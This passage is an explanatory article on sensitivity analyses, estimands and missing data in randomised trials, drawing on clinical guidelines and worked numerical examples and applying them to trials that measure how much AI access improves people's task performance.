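# Sensitivity analysis in randomised trials, and its use in testing AI uplift estimates

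## What does a sensitivity analysis of a randomised trial check?

A randomised trial is an experiment in which chance decides who gets a treatment. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the treatment's effect from the same data under different assumptions, to see whether the conclusion changes. The practice developed in medicine, where some patients always drop out or stop their treatment and researchers have to make assumptions about them. Sensitivity analysis now matters for AI too, because researchers have begun to run randomised trials of how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task, and AI companies and governments use the results as evidence about safety.

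### What randomisation guarantees

Suppose a researcher offers a language course to anyone who wants it, and later finds that the people who took it speak better than those who did not. The course may have helped, or keener people may have signed up. If a coin toss decides who gets a place, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, whether in keenness, age, memory or any other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. These chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

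That guarantee holds at the moment of the coin toss. Afterwards, some people leave before anyone measures their outcomes. Some stop the treatment, and some in the comparison group get it elsewhere. Examiners score some outcomes wrongly, and the statistician compares the groups using a model that simplifies how outcomes arise. Any of these can distort the comparison, even if the toss was fair.

The standard way to preserve the benefit of randomisation is an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which includes everyone randomised, in the group to which they were assigned, whatever they did next. Excluding the people who gave up would undo the randomisation, because those who give up a hard treatment are rarely a random sample of those who started it. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, draws three requirements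 from this principle. The analysis should include everyone relevant to the question, it should keep them in their assigned groups, and the researchers should continue to measure people who stop the treatment and use those measurements. The statistician can meet the first two requirements when analysing the data, but the third depends on participants returning to be measured. When they don't, the statistician has to fill in the missing measurements.

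The guideline also distinguishes stopping treatment from leaving the study. A smoker who throws away her nicotine patches but still answers the questionnaire has stopped treatment, and the researchers know her outcome. A smoker who uses every patch but never answers the questionnaire has left the study, so his outcome is missing. Stopping treatment is an *intercurrent event*, an event after treatment starts that affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. Researchers decide how to handle intercurrent events when they define their question, but they can handle a missing outcome only by making an assumption.

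### Estimand, estimator and estimate

A stop-smoking trial in six UK emergency departments illustrates these terms. *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department (COSTED)* (Pope, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of adults who smoked daily. One group (484 people) got brief advice, an e-cigarette starter kit and a referral to a local stop-smoking service, and the other (488 people) got written details of the service. Six months later, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a breath test for carbon monoxide.

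The *estimand* is the exact treatment effect that a trial aims to measure. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) break it into five parts in *The estimands framework*: the people, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure, and the rule for intercurrent events. For the smoking trial, the estimand would be roughly the difference between the two offers in the proportion of adult daily smokers coming to an emergency department who stay off cigarettes for six months, whether or not they use what the staff gave them. The *estimator* is the method of calculation, here a regression model that allows for differences between the six hospitals, plus a rule that counts anyone without a confirmed answer as still smoking. The *estimate* is the resulting number, 3.3 percentage points.

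That number is a *risk difference*, the percentage who had stopped in one group minus the percentage in the other. In the kit group 35 people (7.2%) had stopped, compared with 20 (4.1%) in the other group, and the difference is 3.3 percentage points after adjusting for hospital. The *risk ratio* is one group's risk divided by the other's, and people in the kit group were 1.76 times as likely to stop. The 95% *confidence interval*, 0.3 to 6.3 points, is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. The *p-value* of 0.032 means that if the kit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 3 trials in 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

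The same trial result leaves a different impression when it is given as a ratio ("76 per cent more likely to quit") than as a difference ("one extra quitter for every 30 people"). *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a checklist that many medical journals endorse for trial reports, asks for both a relative and an absolute figure for yes-or-no outcomes.

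Spelling out an estimand matters because the same trial can give different results for different estimands. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, describe a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. When everyone was counted, whatever treatment they ended up taking, the weekly regimen lowered a standard measure of blood sugar by 0.09 percentage points more than the daily one. If everyone had kept to their assigned insulin and taken nothing else, the difference would have been an estimated 0.18 points. Both figures can be right because they answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is fragile. Cro and colleagues also reviewed 255 trials from six leading medical journals and found that none stated every part of its estimand. In 46% of the trials, a reader with statistical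 training could work out the estimand from the methods.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for error due to chance and assumes the rest of the analysis is correct. In the smoking trial, the analysis relied on a large assumption. At six months, 133 people in the kit group and 171 in the other group had not reported whether they smoked, and another 100 people said they had stopped but declined the breath test. Pope and colleagues counted them all as smokers, which is agreed practice in the field. The recorded data cannot confirm that they were smoking, so this is an untestable assumption in the FDA guideline's sense.

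Pope and colleagues therefore varied the assumption about how many dropouts had stopped smoking. The result stayed statistically significant as long as the odds of having stopped (the chance of stopping divided by the chance of not stopping) were less than a fifth as high among dropouts as among the people who remained. If dropouts were just as likely to have stopped as everyone else, the kit still looked helpful, with an odds ratio of 1.56, but the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 2.76 and so included 1, which means no effect. Readers who think that nearly everyone who drops out of a stop-smoking trial is smoking again can accept the headline result, and those who doubt it can compare their own estimate with the one-fifth threshold.

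In a smaller, invented example, researchers randomly assign 100 people to a training course and 100 to a control group. In the final test, 60 people in the course group and 50 in the control group pass. Ten people in each group never sit the test, and the researchers count them as failures. The risk difference is 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 60/50 = 1.2. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such trial to the next, is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −3.7 to 23.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.15.

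Now let *x* be the number of the ten lost course members who would have passed, and *y* the same number for the control group. The difference becomes

(60 + *x*)/100 − (50 + *y*)/100 = 10 + (*x* − *y*) percentage points.

| Assumption about the ten people lost from each group | Course: passes per 100 | Control: passes per 100 | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All would have failed (main analysis) | 60 | 50 | 10 | −3.7 to 23.7 |
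| All would have passed | 70 | 60 | 10 | −3.1 to 23.1 |
| They resemble those who stayed in their own group | 66.7 | 55.6 | 11.1 | −3.0 to 25.3 |
| Course members would have passed, controls failed | 70 | 50 | 20 | 6.7 to 33.3 |
| Course members would have failed, controls passed | 60 | 60 | 0 | −13.6 to 13.6 |

The third row uses only the 90 people measured in each group. The other rows treat the assumed results as if the researchers had measured them.

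The result depends only on the gap between *x* and *y*. The estimate is 10 points whether we assume that all the lost people failed or that all of them passed. *The protocol for the Be Our Ally Beat Smoking (BOABS) study*, an Australian stop-smoking trial, describes a similar pair of analyses, one assuming that none of the lost participants quit and the other that all of them did. If the groups lose equal numbers, the two analyses must give the same difference, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the result is robust. The protocol also describes a more useful analysis, which assumes that people lost from the intervention group quit at the control group's rate. The result changes if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. Course members might leave because they are struggling, and controls because they have found another course and are doing well. If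 all the lost course members failed and all the lost controls passed, the whole effect disappears. In the other direction, the interval excludes zero as soon as *x* exceeds *y* by four people.

Counting lost people as failures also lowers the success rates themselves. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* gives the example of a treatment with which 20% of smokers truly quit. Researchers who reach everyone will report a quit rate of 20%, those who reach 70% will report 14%, and those who reach 40% will report 8%. Relative measures are less affected. In the invented trial, the risk ratio is 1.2 whether the statistician counts the lost people as failures or leaves them out, because both groups lost the same number.

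Recruiting more people does not solve the problem. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the confidence interval in the main analysis narrows to 5.7 to 14.3 points, and the result is clearly significant. But 100 people are missing from each group, so the possible differences still run from 0 to 20 points.

Besides missing outcomes, a trial involves assumptions about departures from the assigned treatment, scoring and the statistical model. If a dozen people in the control group also took the course, the difference between the groups might be small even though attending has a large effect. Whether someone passes depends on the examiner and the pass mark, and an examiner who knows who took the course can create an apparent effect by marking those people leniently. The statistical model may treat people as independent when they studied together, or rely on approximations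 that fail when very few people pass. For each of these four assumptions, a sensitivity analysis substitutes a plausible alternative and estimates the same estimand again. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) gives three tests that an extra analysis must pass to count as a sensitivity analysis.

### Subgroup analyses and replications

Some researchers use the term more broadly. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) applies it to almost any "what if" question about the data, including whether the results change in subgroups of patients. Under the stricter definition, a subgroup analysis is not a sensitivity analysis, because it changes the people and therefore the estimand. If the e-cigarette kit worked for smokers under 30 and did nothing for those over 60, the average effect would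 still hold, and the researchers would have learned who benefits.

In a replication, researchers run the study again and collect new data. This can expose a fluke, which reanalysing the old data cannot do. It may not expose a bad assumption, since a second team that also counts dropouts as failures will repeat the first team's mistake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites recent figures on replication and reanalysis in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of published claims showed the same pattern with new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original result. The reanalysis figure is more worrying here because chance differences between samples cannot explain it.

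### Trials of AI uplift

*Uplift is* the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, and an *uplift trial* is a randomised trial that compares performance with and without that access. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the word a misnomer because the change may be zero or negative. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, apply it to any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

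Developers turned to such trials partly because they could no longer rely on a cheaper kind of evidence. For some years they could cite a model's poor scores on biology tests as a sign that it would not help anyone do harm. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A co-author of one uplift trial wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that benchmarks alone can no longer settle whether a model would help someone do harm. A trial can measure whether a beginner can turn a model's answers into working results in a laboratory, which a high test score does not show.

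*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core laboratory tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect was not significant, but AI could still have more than doubled the success rate. Twenty-five participants left early or attended too few sessions, and the researchers counted them as non-completers, the same rule as in the invented example.

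Results like these inform decisions about releasing models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon researchers, note that the major developers' safety frameworks tie deployment to risk thresholds. They define uplift as what a model adds beyond public tools such as a search engine, and their own trial informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. Paskov and colleagues, who discussed 16 studies with practitioners, report that governments have taken an interest too. Those studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, little more than half the size of the invented trial. With 55 people in each group, the invented trial's 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18.5 points either side, even if every assumption in the analysis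 held.

The assumptions still need questioning. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out that control participants in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but those in an uplift trial can use a commercial chatbot at home. Such use would tend to make the two groups' results more similar.

The direction of that error matters more in a study of AI uplift than in a trial of a new medicine. In most drug trials, the main concern is to avoid approving a useless drug, so researchers regard an assumption that shrinks the effect as cautious. When the worry is that AI helps people do harm, the same assumption is dangerous because it can hide a real effect. The FDA guideline contains a similar warning about trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because patients who stop their assigned drug or take another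 can make the two drugs look more alike than they are.

A developer also cannot wait for someone to repeat the trial. According to METR, the novice study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A replication would test different models, probably after the release decision.

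## Which extra analyses count, and what do clinical standards ask for?

A developer who cannot wait for a replication has to judge a result from one trial's data. Statisticians can reanalyse those data in dozens of ways, but many reanalyses could never reveal a weakness in the main result, and others suggest a problem where there is none. Medical statisticians have therefore tried to settle which extra analyses really test a result, and drug regulators have written part of the statisticians' answer into guidelines.

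### Three questions for an extra analysis

Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers put three questions to each extra analysis while they are writing the analysis plan, before they have seen any outcomes:

1. Does it address the same question as the main analysis?
2. Could it lead to a different conclusion?
3. If it did, would there be real doubt about which of the two to believe?

If any answer is no, the analysis is not a sensitivity analysis, though it may still be worth doing for another reason.

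The Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study, a trial of screening for dangerous bulges in the main artery of the abdomen, shows how two sound analyses can address different questions. The researchers randomly chose which of 67,800 men to invite for an ultrasound scan, and 20% of those invited declined. The main analysis compared all the invited men with all the others, which estimated the effect of an invitation. Another analysis estimated the complier average causal effect, which here is the effect of the scan on men who would attend if invited. The first estimate is useful to a health service deciding whether to send invitations, and the second to a man deciding whether to accept one. Suppose scanning prevented 10 deaths for every 10,000 men who attended (an invented figure). Inviting 10,000 men would then prevent 8 deaths, because only 8,000 would attend, and the difference between the two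 figures would not cast doubt on either.

For the same reason, Morris and colleagues object to checking an intention-to-treat analysis with a *per-protocol analysis*, which includes only participants who followed the protocol. They find it hard to say exactly what question a per-protocol analysis addresses, but it is clearly not the same question that an intention-to-treat analysis addresses.

Morris and colleagues use a planned trial of Baduanjin, a Chinese exercise routine, in 222 college students to illustrate an analysis that cannot give a different answer from the main one. Suppose the main analysis compares the average back strength of the students who turn up for the final test. The researchers worry about those who don't, so they fill the gaps by *multiple imputation*, in which a statistical model generates several plausible values for each missing result and the statistician combines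 the analyses of the completed datasets. If the model assumes that missing students resemble the measured students in their own group, the filled-in values will have the same average as the real ones, and the comparison will hardly change. Morris and colleagues liken this to running the same analysis twice and being reassured that the results agree. They recommend trying to invent a dataset in which the two analyses disagree, which should be easy for anyone worried about a particular feature of the data.

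The training-course example from the previous section passes this test at the planning stage but fails it once the actual losses are known. When the trial is planned, the course group might lose 20 people and the control group 5. Counting all of them as passes instead of failures would then add 15 points to the difference between the groups, so the two analyses could disagree. In the example, each group ends up losing ten people, so the same change raises both pass rates equally and leaves the difference unchanged. The test is therefore worth repeating when follow-up ends.

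An analysis may also give a different answer that nobody should believe. Suppose half the results in a group are missing and the statistician fills every gap with the average of the rest. The group's average stays the same, but its standard error roughly halves, because the calculation treats the filled-in values as real measurements. An insignificant difference may then become significant. Morris and colleagues reject such single imputation for this reason. They also reject an analysis that ignores clustering when the researchers randomised whole groups, such as clinics, because people in the same clinic tend to have similar results. If it disagreed with an analysis that allowed for clustering, everyone would believe the one that allowed for it. Comparing two respectable ways of allowing for clustering is reasonable, because statisticians often can't be sure which is better.

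They allow an exception when the better analysis is impractical. In the Paramedic trial, researchers randomly chose which ambulances would carry a mechanical device for chest compressions. Crews moved between ambulances, and both moved between sites, so results could be correlated among patients who shared a vehicle, crew or site. The principal analysis accounted only for the vehicle, because a model with all three might have required new methods and software.

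For the exercise trial, Morris and colleagues describe a sensitivity analysis that passes all three tests. The main analysis would fill in missing strength values using each student's other recorded results, such as fitness and stress. The sensitivity analysis would assume that weaker students are more likely to miss the strength test, so it would subtract one unit from every filled-in value and repeat the comparison. Other versions could subtract more, or subtract in one group only. The one-group version is usually more demanding because, as in the training-course example, equal changes to both groups cancel out.

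### The broad list and what it costs

Morris and colleagues took several of their failing examples from advice in *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials*, published the year before. The tutorial accepts many more reanalyses than they do. Researchers can drop extreme values, leave out people who broke the protocol, or regroup participants by the treatment they received. They can fill in missing data or ignore them, change the threshold for success, allow for clustering or not, adjust for chance differences between the groups at the start, and assume a different statistical distribution.

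One of its examples is a trial of online screening and brief advice about alcohol for university students. The advice had no significant effect among all 2,336 students who answered the follow-up survey, but it seemed to reduce weekly drinking slightly among the 408 who had been risky drinkers at the start. The second analysis covered a different population, so it had a different estimand. Both results could be correct, because advice on cutting down can do little for students who hardly drink. The tutorial, however, concludes that the disagreement might make a reader less confident in the trial.

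The broad list can also create false confidence. In a trial of surgery for chronic back pain, the intention-to-treat analysis and an analysis by treatment received both found no significant difference between surgery and other care. The tutorial counts this agreement as support, but two analyses with different flaws can agree by accident. Patients who switch treatments may be in worse pain, or less willing to take risks, than those who don't, so grouping patients by treatment received loses randomisation's protection against bias.

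The two papers agree on some cases. For example, both approve of a reanalysis in a trial of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and low white-cell counts. A patient counted as a success only if they met five criteria, one of which was that their fever resolved. Doctors can define fever resolution in several ways, so the researchers tried other definitions, and more patients counted as successes under the looser ones.

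The broad definition lets a research team without a specialist statistician work through the list and find problems it had not considered. It also lets readers see more of the data, and the tutorial requires a clear reason for each analysis. However, disagreement between analyses becomes hard to interpret, since it may mean that an assumption matters or only that the analyses answer different questions. The broad definition can also be unfair to a treatment that works. In training slides on estimands, ICH (2021), the international council that writes common guidelines for drug trials, warns that demanding agreement across a wide range of analyses could make it unjustifiably harder to prove that a drug works.

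With the narrow definition, a disagreement between analyses points to a specific assumption, and researchers have fewer analyses to run. But someone has to judge whether two questions are the same and whether an alternative assumption is plausible, and a team with an awkward result has a motive to say that the analysis behind it answers a different question. Classifying the analyses in the plan, before seeing results by group, removes most of that temptation.

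### One drug trial, five estimands

It is hard to judge whether two analyses address the same question if nobody has stated the question exactly. Drug regulators addressed this problem in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, adopted on 20 November 2019 and usually called E9(R1). The FDA edition cited in the previous section is the same guideline with small changes of wording.

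E9(R1) defines an estimand by the five parts, or attributes, described in the previous section. It offers five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and researchers can use different strategies for different events in the same trial.

ICH's slides apply all five to an imaginary Drug X for a long-lasting disease that does not threaten life. The trial compares Drug X with a placebo after six months. Giving patients a placebo is ethical only if those who don't improve can stop and take *rescue medication*, another drug that relieves the symptoms. Taking it is an intercurrent event.

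Some invented numbers show how much the choice of strategy matters. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and that randomisation has given both groups the same mix:

- 50 patients would never need rescue medication. They improve by 12 points on a symptom scale with Drug X and by 8 with the placebo.
- 30 patients would need it only if they were on the placebo. They improve by 6 points with Drug X.
- 20 patients would need it in either group.

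Patients who take rescue medication have not improved at all when they start it. By month six they have improved by 5 points, and without the medication they would have improved by 2 points.

| Strategy | How the analysis handles a patient who takes rescue medication | Drug X | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the score at month six anyway | 8.8 | 6.5 | 2.3 points |
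| Hypothetical | Estimates the score at month six had rescue medication been unavailable | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 points |
| Composite | Counts the patient as a failure (success means improving by at least 5 points without rescue medication) | 80% | 50% | 30 percentage points |
| While on treatment | Uses the last score before rescue medication | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 points |
| Principal stratum | Includes only patients who would not need rescue medication in either group | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 points |

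All five differences describe the same 200 patients, and none is a check on another.

Under the *treatment policy* strategy, rescue medication is part of both treatments. The trial compares starting on Drug X with starting on the placebo, and patients in both groups add rescue medication if necessary. The difference between the groups is small because many placebo patients take something that works. Regulators often prefer this strategy because researchers can measure everything it requires as long as patients keep attending follow-up visits.

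A *hypothetical* strategy requires scores that nobody can observe, in this case the scores that patients who took rescue medication would have had without it. Researchers also have to specify the hypothetical situation. ICH considers it useful to know a drug's effect if no rescue medication were available. It sees little use in knowing the effect if patients who stopped taking the drug because of side effects had tolerated it. The effect if every patient had finished the treatment is too vague, because it doesn't specify what would have made them finish.

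The *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so analysts don't have to guess at scores. The result is harder to interpret, because a patient who needed one week of rescue medication counts the same as one who never improved. The *while on treatment* strategy also uses only real measurements, but it can make a drug look better or worse than it is if the drug changes how long patients stay on treatment. In the example, it compares scores taken at different times, and more of the early ones come from the placebo group.

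A *principal stratum* is a set of patients defined by what would happen to them under both treatments. These patients are hard to identify because each receives only one treatment. If a patient takes Drug X and needs no rescue medication, researchers can't observe whether she would have needed it on the placebo. They have to infer who belongs to the stratum from other characteristics, which requires strong assumptions.

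Comparing only the patients in each group who did not take rescue medication, as a per-protocol analysis might, does not solve this. In the invented trial, 80 such patients on Drug X improved by an average of 9.75 points and 50 on the placebo improved by an average of 8, a difference of 1.75. The true effect in patients who never need rescue medication is 4 points. The comparison understates this effect because Drug X kept 30 harder-to-treat patients off rescue medication. They count towards the Drug X average, while similar patients on the placebo took rescue medication and are excluded.

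The same confusion occurred in a real application for approval. ICH describes a company that tested dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and discarded measurements taken after patients started rescue medication, filling each gap with the patient's last earlier value. FDA's reviewer used all the measurements and called this a sensitivity analysis. Under E9(R1), the company estimated the effect without rescue medication, while the reviewer estimated the effect with it. ICH concludes that these were two different questions, as with the insulin figures in the previous section. The company had never stated its estimand, and the reviewer preferred a different one.

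Uplift trials involve the same choice when someone in the control group uses a chatbot at home. A treatment policy estimand includes that person's result, because people without assigned access may well find an AI system elsewhere. A hypothetical estimand concerns how the person would have performed with no AI. If a safety team wants to know how much AI improves performance compared with having no AI, the treatment policy estimate may be too low for that purpose, even if the analysis is correct.

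### When a measurement is missing

The estimand also determines which measurements are missing, so the amount of missing data in a trial can differ between estimands even though the records are the same. Suppose a patient in the Drug X trial stops treatment and leaves the study before month six. Her month-six score is missing for a treatment policy estimand, but not for an estimand that counts stopping as failure, because her outcome is already known. FDA, in its edition, defines missing data as data that would have been meaningful for a given estimand but were not collected.

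Researchers make a mistake when they treat every absent result as missing data. ICH describes a trial in people dying of cancer that measured weight, strength and quality of life at week 12. Some patients died before then, and the analysis plan called for estimating their week-12 results as if they were missing, although those results did not exist. Death was an intercurrent event, so the researchers needed to decide beforehand which effect they wanted to estimate in a group where some people would die.

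A subtler mistake is to stop measuring people once they stop treatment. The statistician then has to fill in their missing results, often by assuming that these people resemble patients who stayed on treatment. According to FDA's edition, this assumption is often implausible. If some people who stopped treatment still came back for measurement, their results are a better guide to the results of those who didn't. The guideline also recommends recording why each measurement is missing, because a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up" may have quit when the drug didn't work.

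### Sensitivity and supplementary analyses

E9(R1) separates sensitivity analyses, which keep the main analysis's estimand, from *supplementary analyses*, which help people to understand the trial in other ways. Regulators should generally give supplementary analyses less weight. Estimating the complier effect in the aneurysm trial would be a supplementary analysis. So would estimating Drug X's advantage under a composite strategy, if the main analysis used a treatment policy strategy.

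This changed the position of the original 1998 E9 guideline, which defined robustness as including sensitivity to the choice of analytic approach. The 2013 tutorial quoted that definition in support of its broad list. The original guideline also recommended planning both an analysis of nearly everyone randomised and a per-protocol analysis, and treated agreement between them as a reason for confidence. The 2019 addendum concentrates on the assumptions of one agreed method. It warns that researchers may be unable to state a relevant estimand for a per-protocol analysis, and that such an analysis might add nothing once they have defined a better estimand.

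The guideline advises researchers to state the assumptions of the main analysis and vary them in a structured way, because changing several at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. They should plan more sensitivity analyses when the main analysis relies on many or strong assumptions. They may also report a *tipping point* analysis, which shows how far an assumption has to be wrong before the conclusion changes. If they cannot examine the important assumptions thoroughly, that combination of estimand and method may be unfit for a regulatory decision. In the Drug X example, the hypothetical estimate depends on assumed scores for 20 patients in one group and 50 in the other, so it needs much more testing than the treatment policy estimate.

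### What researchers have to report

The strongest demand came before E9(R1), in the US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), which recommends that every clinical trial include sensitivity analyses in its primary report. It would make one kind mandatory, an examination of the assumptions about why data are missing, because two models may fit every recorded result equally well and imply quite different values for the missing ones.

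The Council also considered what to do when analyses disagree, and found no scientific consensus. Researchers can report the highest and lowest effects that plausible assumptions produce, or find the assumptions that would overturn the main conclusion and judge whether those are plausible. If they have good prior information, they can average across assumptions. Whichever they choose, the Council advises them to weight each analysis by how reasonable its assumptions are. Counting how many analyses agree would ignore differences in plausibility. A contrary result that depends on an extreme assumption need not change the conclusion, but one whose assumptions are about as plausible as those of the main analysis deserves substantial weight.

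Medical journals ask for less. The 2013 tutorial criticised reporting guidelines for trials because none dealt specifically with sensitivity analyses. The current checklist, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covers them in two items. Item 21d covers the methods for "any additional analyses (e.g., subgroup and sensitivity analyses)", and item 28 covers the results of "any other analyses performed". Both items require authors to distinguish prespecified analyses from those added later. Two new items also require authors to state who is in each analysis, and in which group, and how they handled missing data.

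A trial report with no sensitivity analysis could satisfy these items, because they apply only to analyses that the researchers chose to do. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT is a guide to reporting and does not recommend how to design or analyse a trial. The checklist also groups sensitivity analyses with subgroup analyses, so an author can comply while leaving readers to work out whether an extra analysis kept the same estimand.

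SPIRIT 2025 is the matching checklist for trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial begins. The SPIRIT and CONSORT groups updated the two checklists together and aligned their wording so that readers can compare the planned analysis with the published one. CONSORT now requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Readers need these documents to check whether the authors planned an analysis in advance.

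E9(R1) goes further than either checklist on content. The protocol and analysis plan should name a primary estimand, a main analysis that fits it and a suitable sensitivity analysis. The trial report should give the results of the main, sensitivity and supplementary analyses and say whether the researchers planned each one in advance, added it while they were still *blinded* (unaware of who had received which treatment), or added it after unblinding. CONSORT groups the last two together, although an analysis added by a blinded team is much less open to suspicion. The report should also give the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group. In the Drug X trial, readers would then see that 50 placebo patients and only 20 Drug X patients took rescue medication, which explains most of the spread between the five estimates.

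### What practitioners still find unclear

Parts of E9(R1) still cause disagreement after more than five years of use. In December 2025, the Estimands Implementation Working Group, which is sponsored by European associations of drug companies and of their statisticians, set out the difficulties in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The group asks ICH to publish a set of questions and answers. Drug companies have an interest in predictable rules, but anyone can check most of the group's points against the text of the guideline.

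Practitioners use "supplementary analysis" in three ways. Some mean a different statistical method applied to the same estimand. Others mean an analysis that changes one attribute of the estimand, such as by defining the outcome slightly differently. Still others mean information that helps to interpret an estimate, such as how many patients in each group took extra medication and when.

These readings put the same analysis in different categories. Trying other definitions of a resolved fever is a sensitivity analysis according to Morris and colleagues, because the question is the same and only the way of measuring the answer is in doubt. If any change to the outcome makes an analysis supplementary, regulators should give it less weight. A sensible compromise is to consider the purpose of the definition. Alternative definitions test an assumption about measurement when researchers want to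 know whether a fever has gone and nobody is sure how best to tell. Dropping fever from the list of five requirements, which the antifungal researchers also tried, changes what counts as success. The first reading causes a similar problem. A second statistical method may rest on different, equally plausible assumptions about missing data, and comparing it with the main analysis would then be a sensitivity analysis by Morris and colleagues' definition.

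The definition of an intercurrent event is also unsettled. E9(R1) limits it to events after treatment starts, but a patient may withdraw between random assignment and the first dose, or wait weeks while a laboratory manufactures a personalised cell therapy. Fletcher and colleagues ask whether the definition should instead cover events from assignment onwards. They also report disagreement about mishandled laboratory samples. Some people call the mishandling an intercurrent event because no measurement exists, while others call the result missing data because the patient's blood had a value that nobody recorded. The second view fits the purpose of the distinction better, because mishandling a sample changes nothing about the patient or the treatment.

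Practitioners disagree about whether to list every conceivable intercurrent event or only the likely ones, and whether a trial in a mild disease has to mention death. The definition of the treatment policy strategy, the one regulators like best, is also puzzling. The guideline calls the intercurrent event irrelevant to the treatment effect, but in the next paragraph calls it part of the treatments being compared. Rescue medication, for example, can hardly be irrelevant to the effect if it is part of the treatment.

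Finally, the working group complains that some regulators agreed a primary estimand with a company before the trial, then requested a different one during the review and gave it priority in the decision. The agreed sensitivity analyses may then be of little use, because they test the assumptions behind an estimate that the regulator has set aside.

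## What if some participants' outcomes are missing?

Even when a company and a regulator agree on the estimand, they still have to decide what to assume about people whose outcomes nobody measured. There are often many such people. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* (Tan, Cro and colleagues, 2021) covered 118 trials in two leading medical journals that had used multiple imputation. Typically 10% of the main outcomes were missing, and in one trial 38% were.

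### Three kinds of missing data

Suppose the training course from the earlier example ends with a test scored from 0 to 100. Researchers assign 100 people to the course and 100 to a control group. All the controls sit the test and average 50 points, but only 80 course members sit it, and they average 54. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 10 points in both groups. The estimated effect is 4.0 points, with a standard error of 10 × √(1/80 + 1/100) = 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9.

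The 20 absent scores are *missing completely at random* if their absence has nothing to do with the participants, for example because a clerk lost 20 papers. The other 80 are then a fair sample of the group, and the trial loses only precision.

Scores are *missing at random* if, given the recorded data, whether a score is missing does not depend on its value. Suppose a course has 100 members, and half of them did badly on an entry test. Of those 50 weak starters, 15 skip the final test, compared with 5 of the 50 strong starters. The weak starters who take it average 45 and the strong starters 61. The 80 scores average 54, but strong starters are over-represented among them. If the absentees would have scored like the test-takers with similar entry results, the statistician can weight the two halves equally, which lowers the average to 53.

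The scores are *missing not at random* if whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after the statistician adjusts for the recorded data. This happens if, among people with the same entry result, those who learnt least stay away. *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* warns that the missing-at-random assumption is often implausible when patients report their own outcomes, because their health affects whether they reply.

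The recorded data can provide evidence against the first assumption. If the people who left had lower entry scores than those who stayed, the losses were probably not completely random. Only 11 of the 118 trials that Tan and colleagues reviewed reported comparing the people who left with those who stayed.

No such comparison can separate the second assumption from the third. Leave the entry test aside, and the average for the whole course group is

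0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × (the average the 20 absentees would have scored).

If the absentees would have averaged 54, their scores are missing at random and the group's average is 54. If they would have averaged 44, their scores are missing not at random and the group's average is 52. The researchers can't tell which is true from the 80 scores they have, because those scores are the same in both cases. A bigger trial would estimate the 54 more precisely but wouldn't show what the absentees would have scored.

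Researchers can still argue for one assumption over another. White, Horton and colleagues (2011), in *Strategy for intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, consider the missing at random assumption plausible if most of the data are missing because of administrative error, but implausible if patients disappeared because their disease got worse and nobody recorded the change.

### Filling each gap with a single value

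For many years, researchers often replaced a missing outcome with the person's last recorded result, a method called *last observation carried forward*. White and colleagues describe a trial that used this method to test a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. A critic objected that the analysis effectively assumed that the disease stops progressing when a person leaves the trial. The trial's researchers replied that their method was conservative, meaning that it was more likely to understate the drug's benefit than to exaggerate it.

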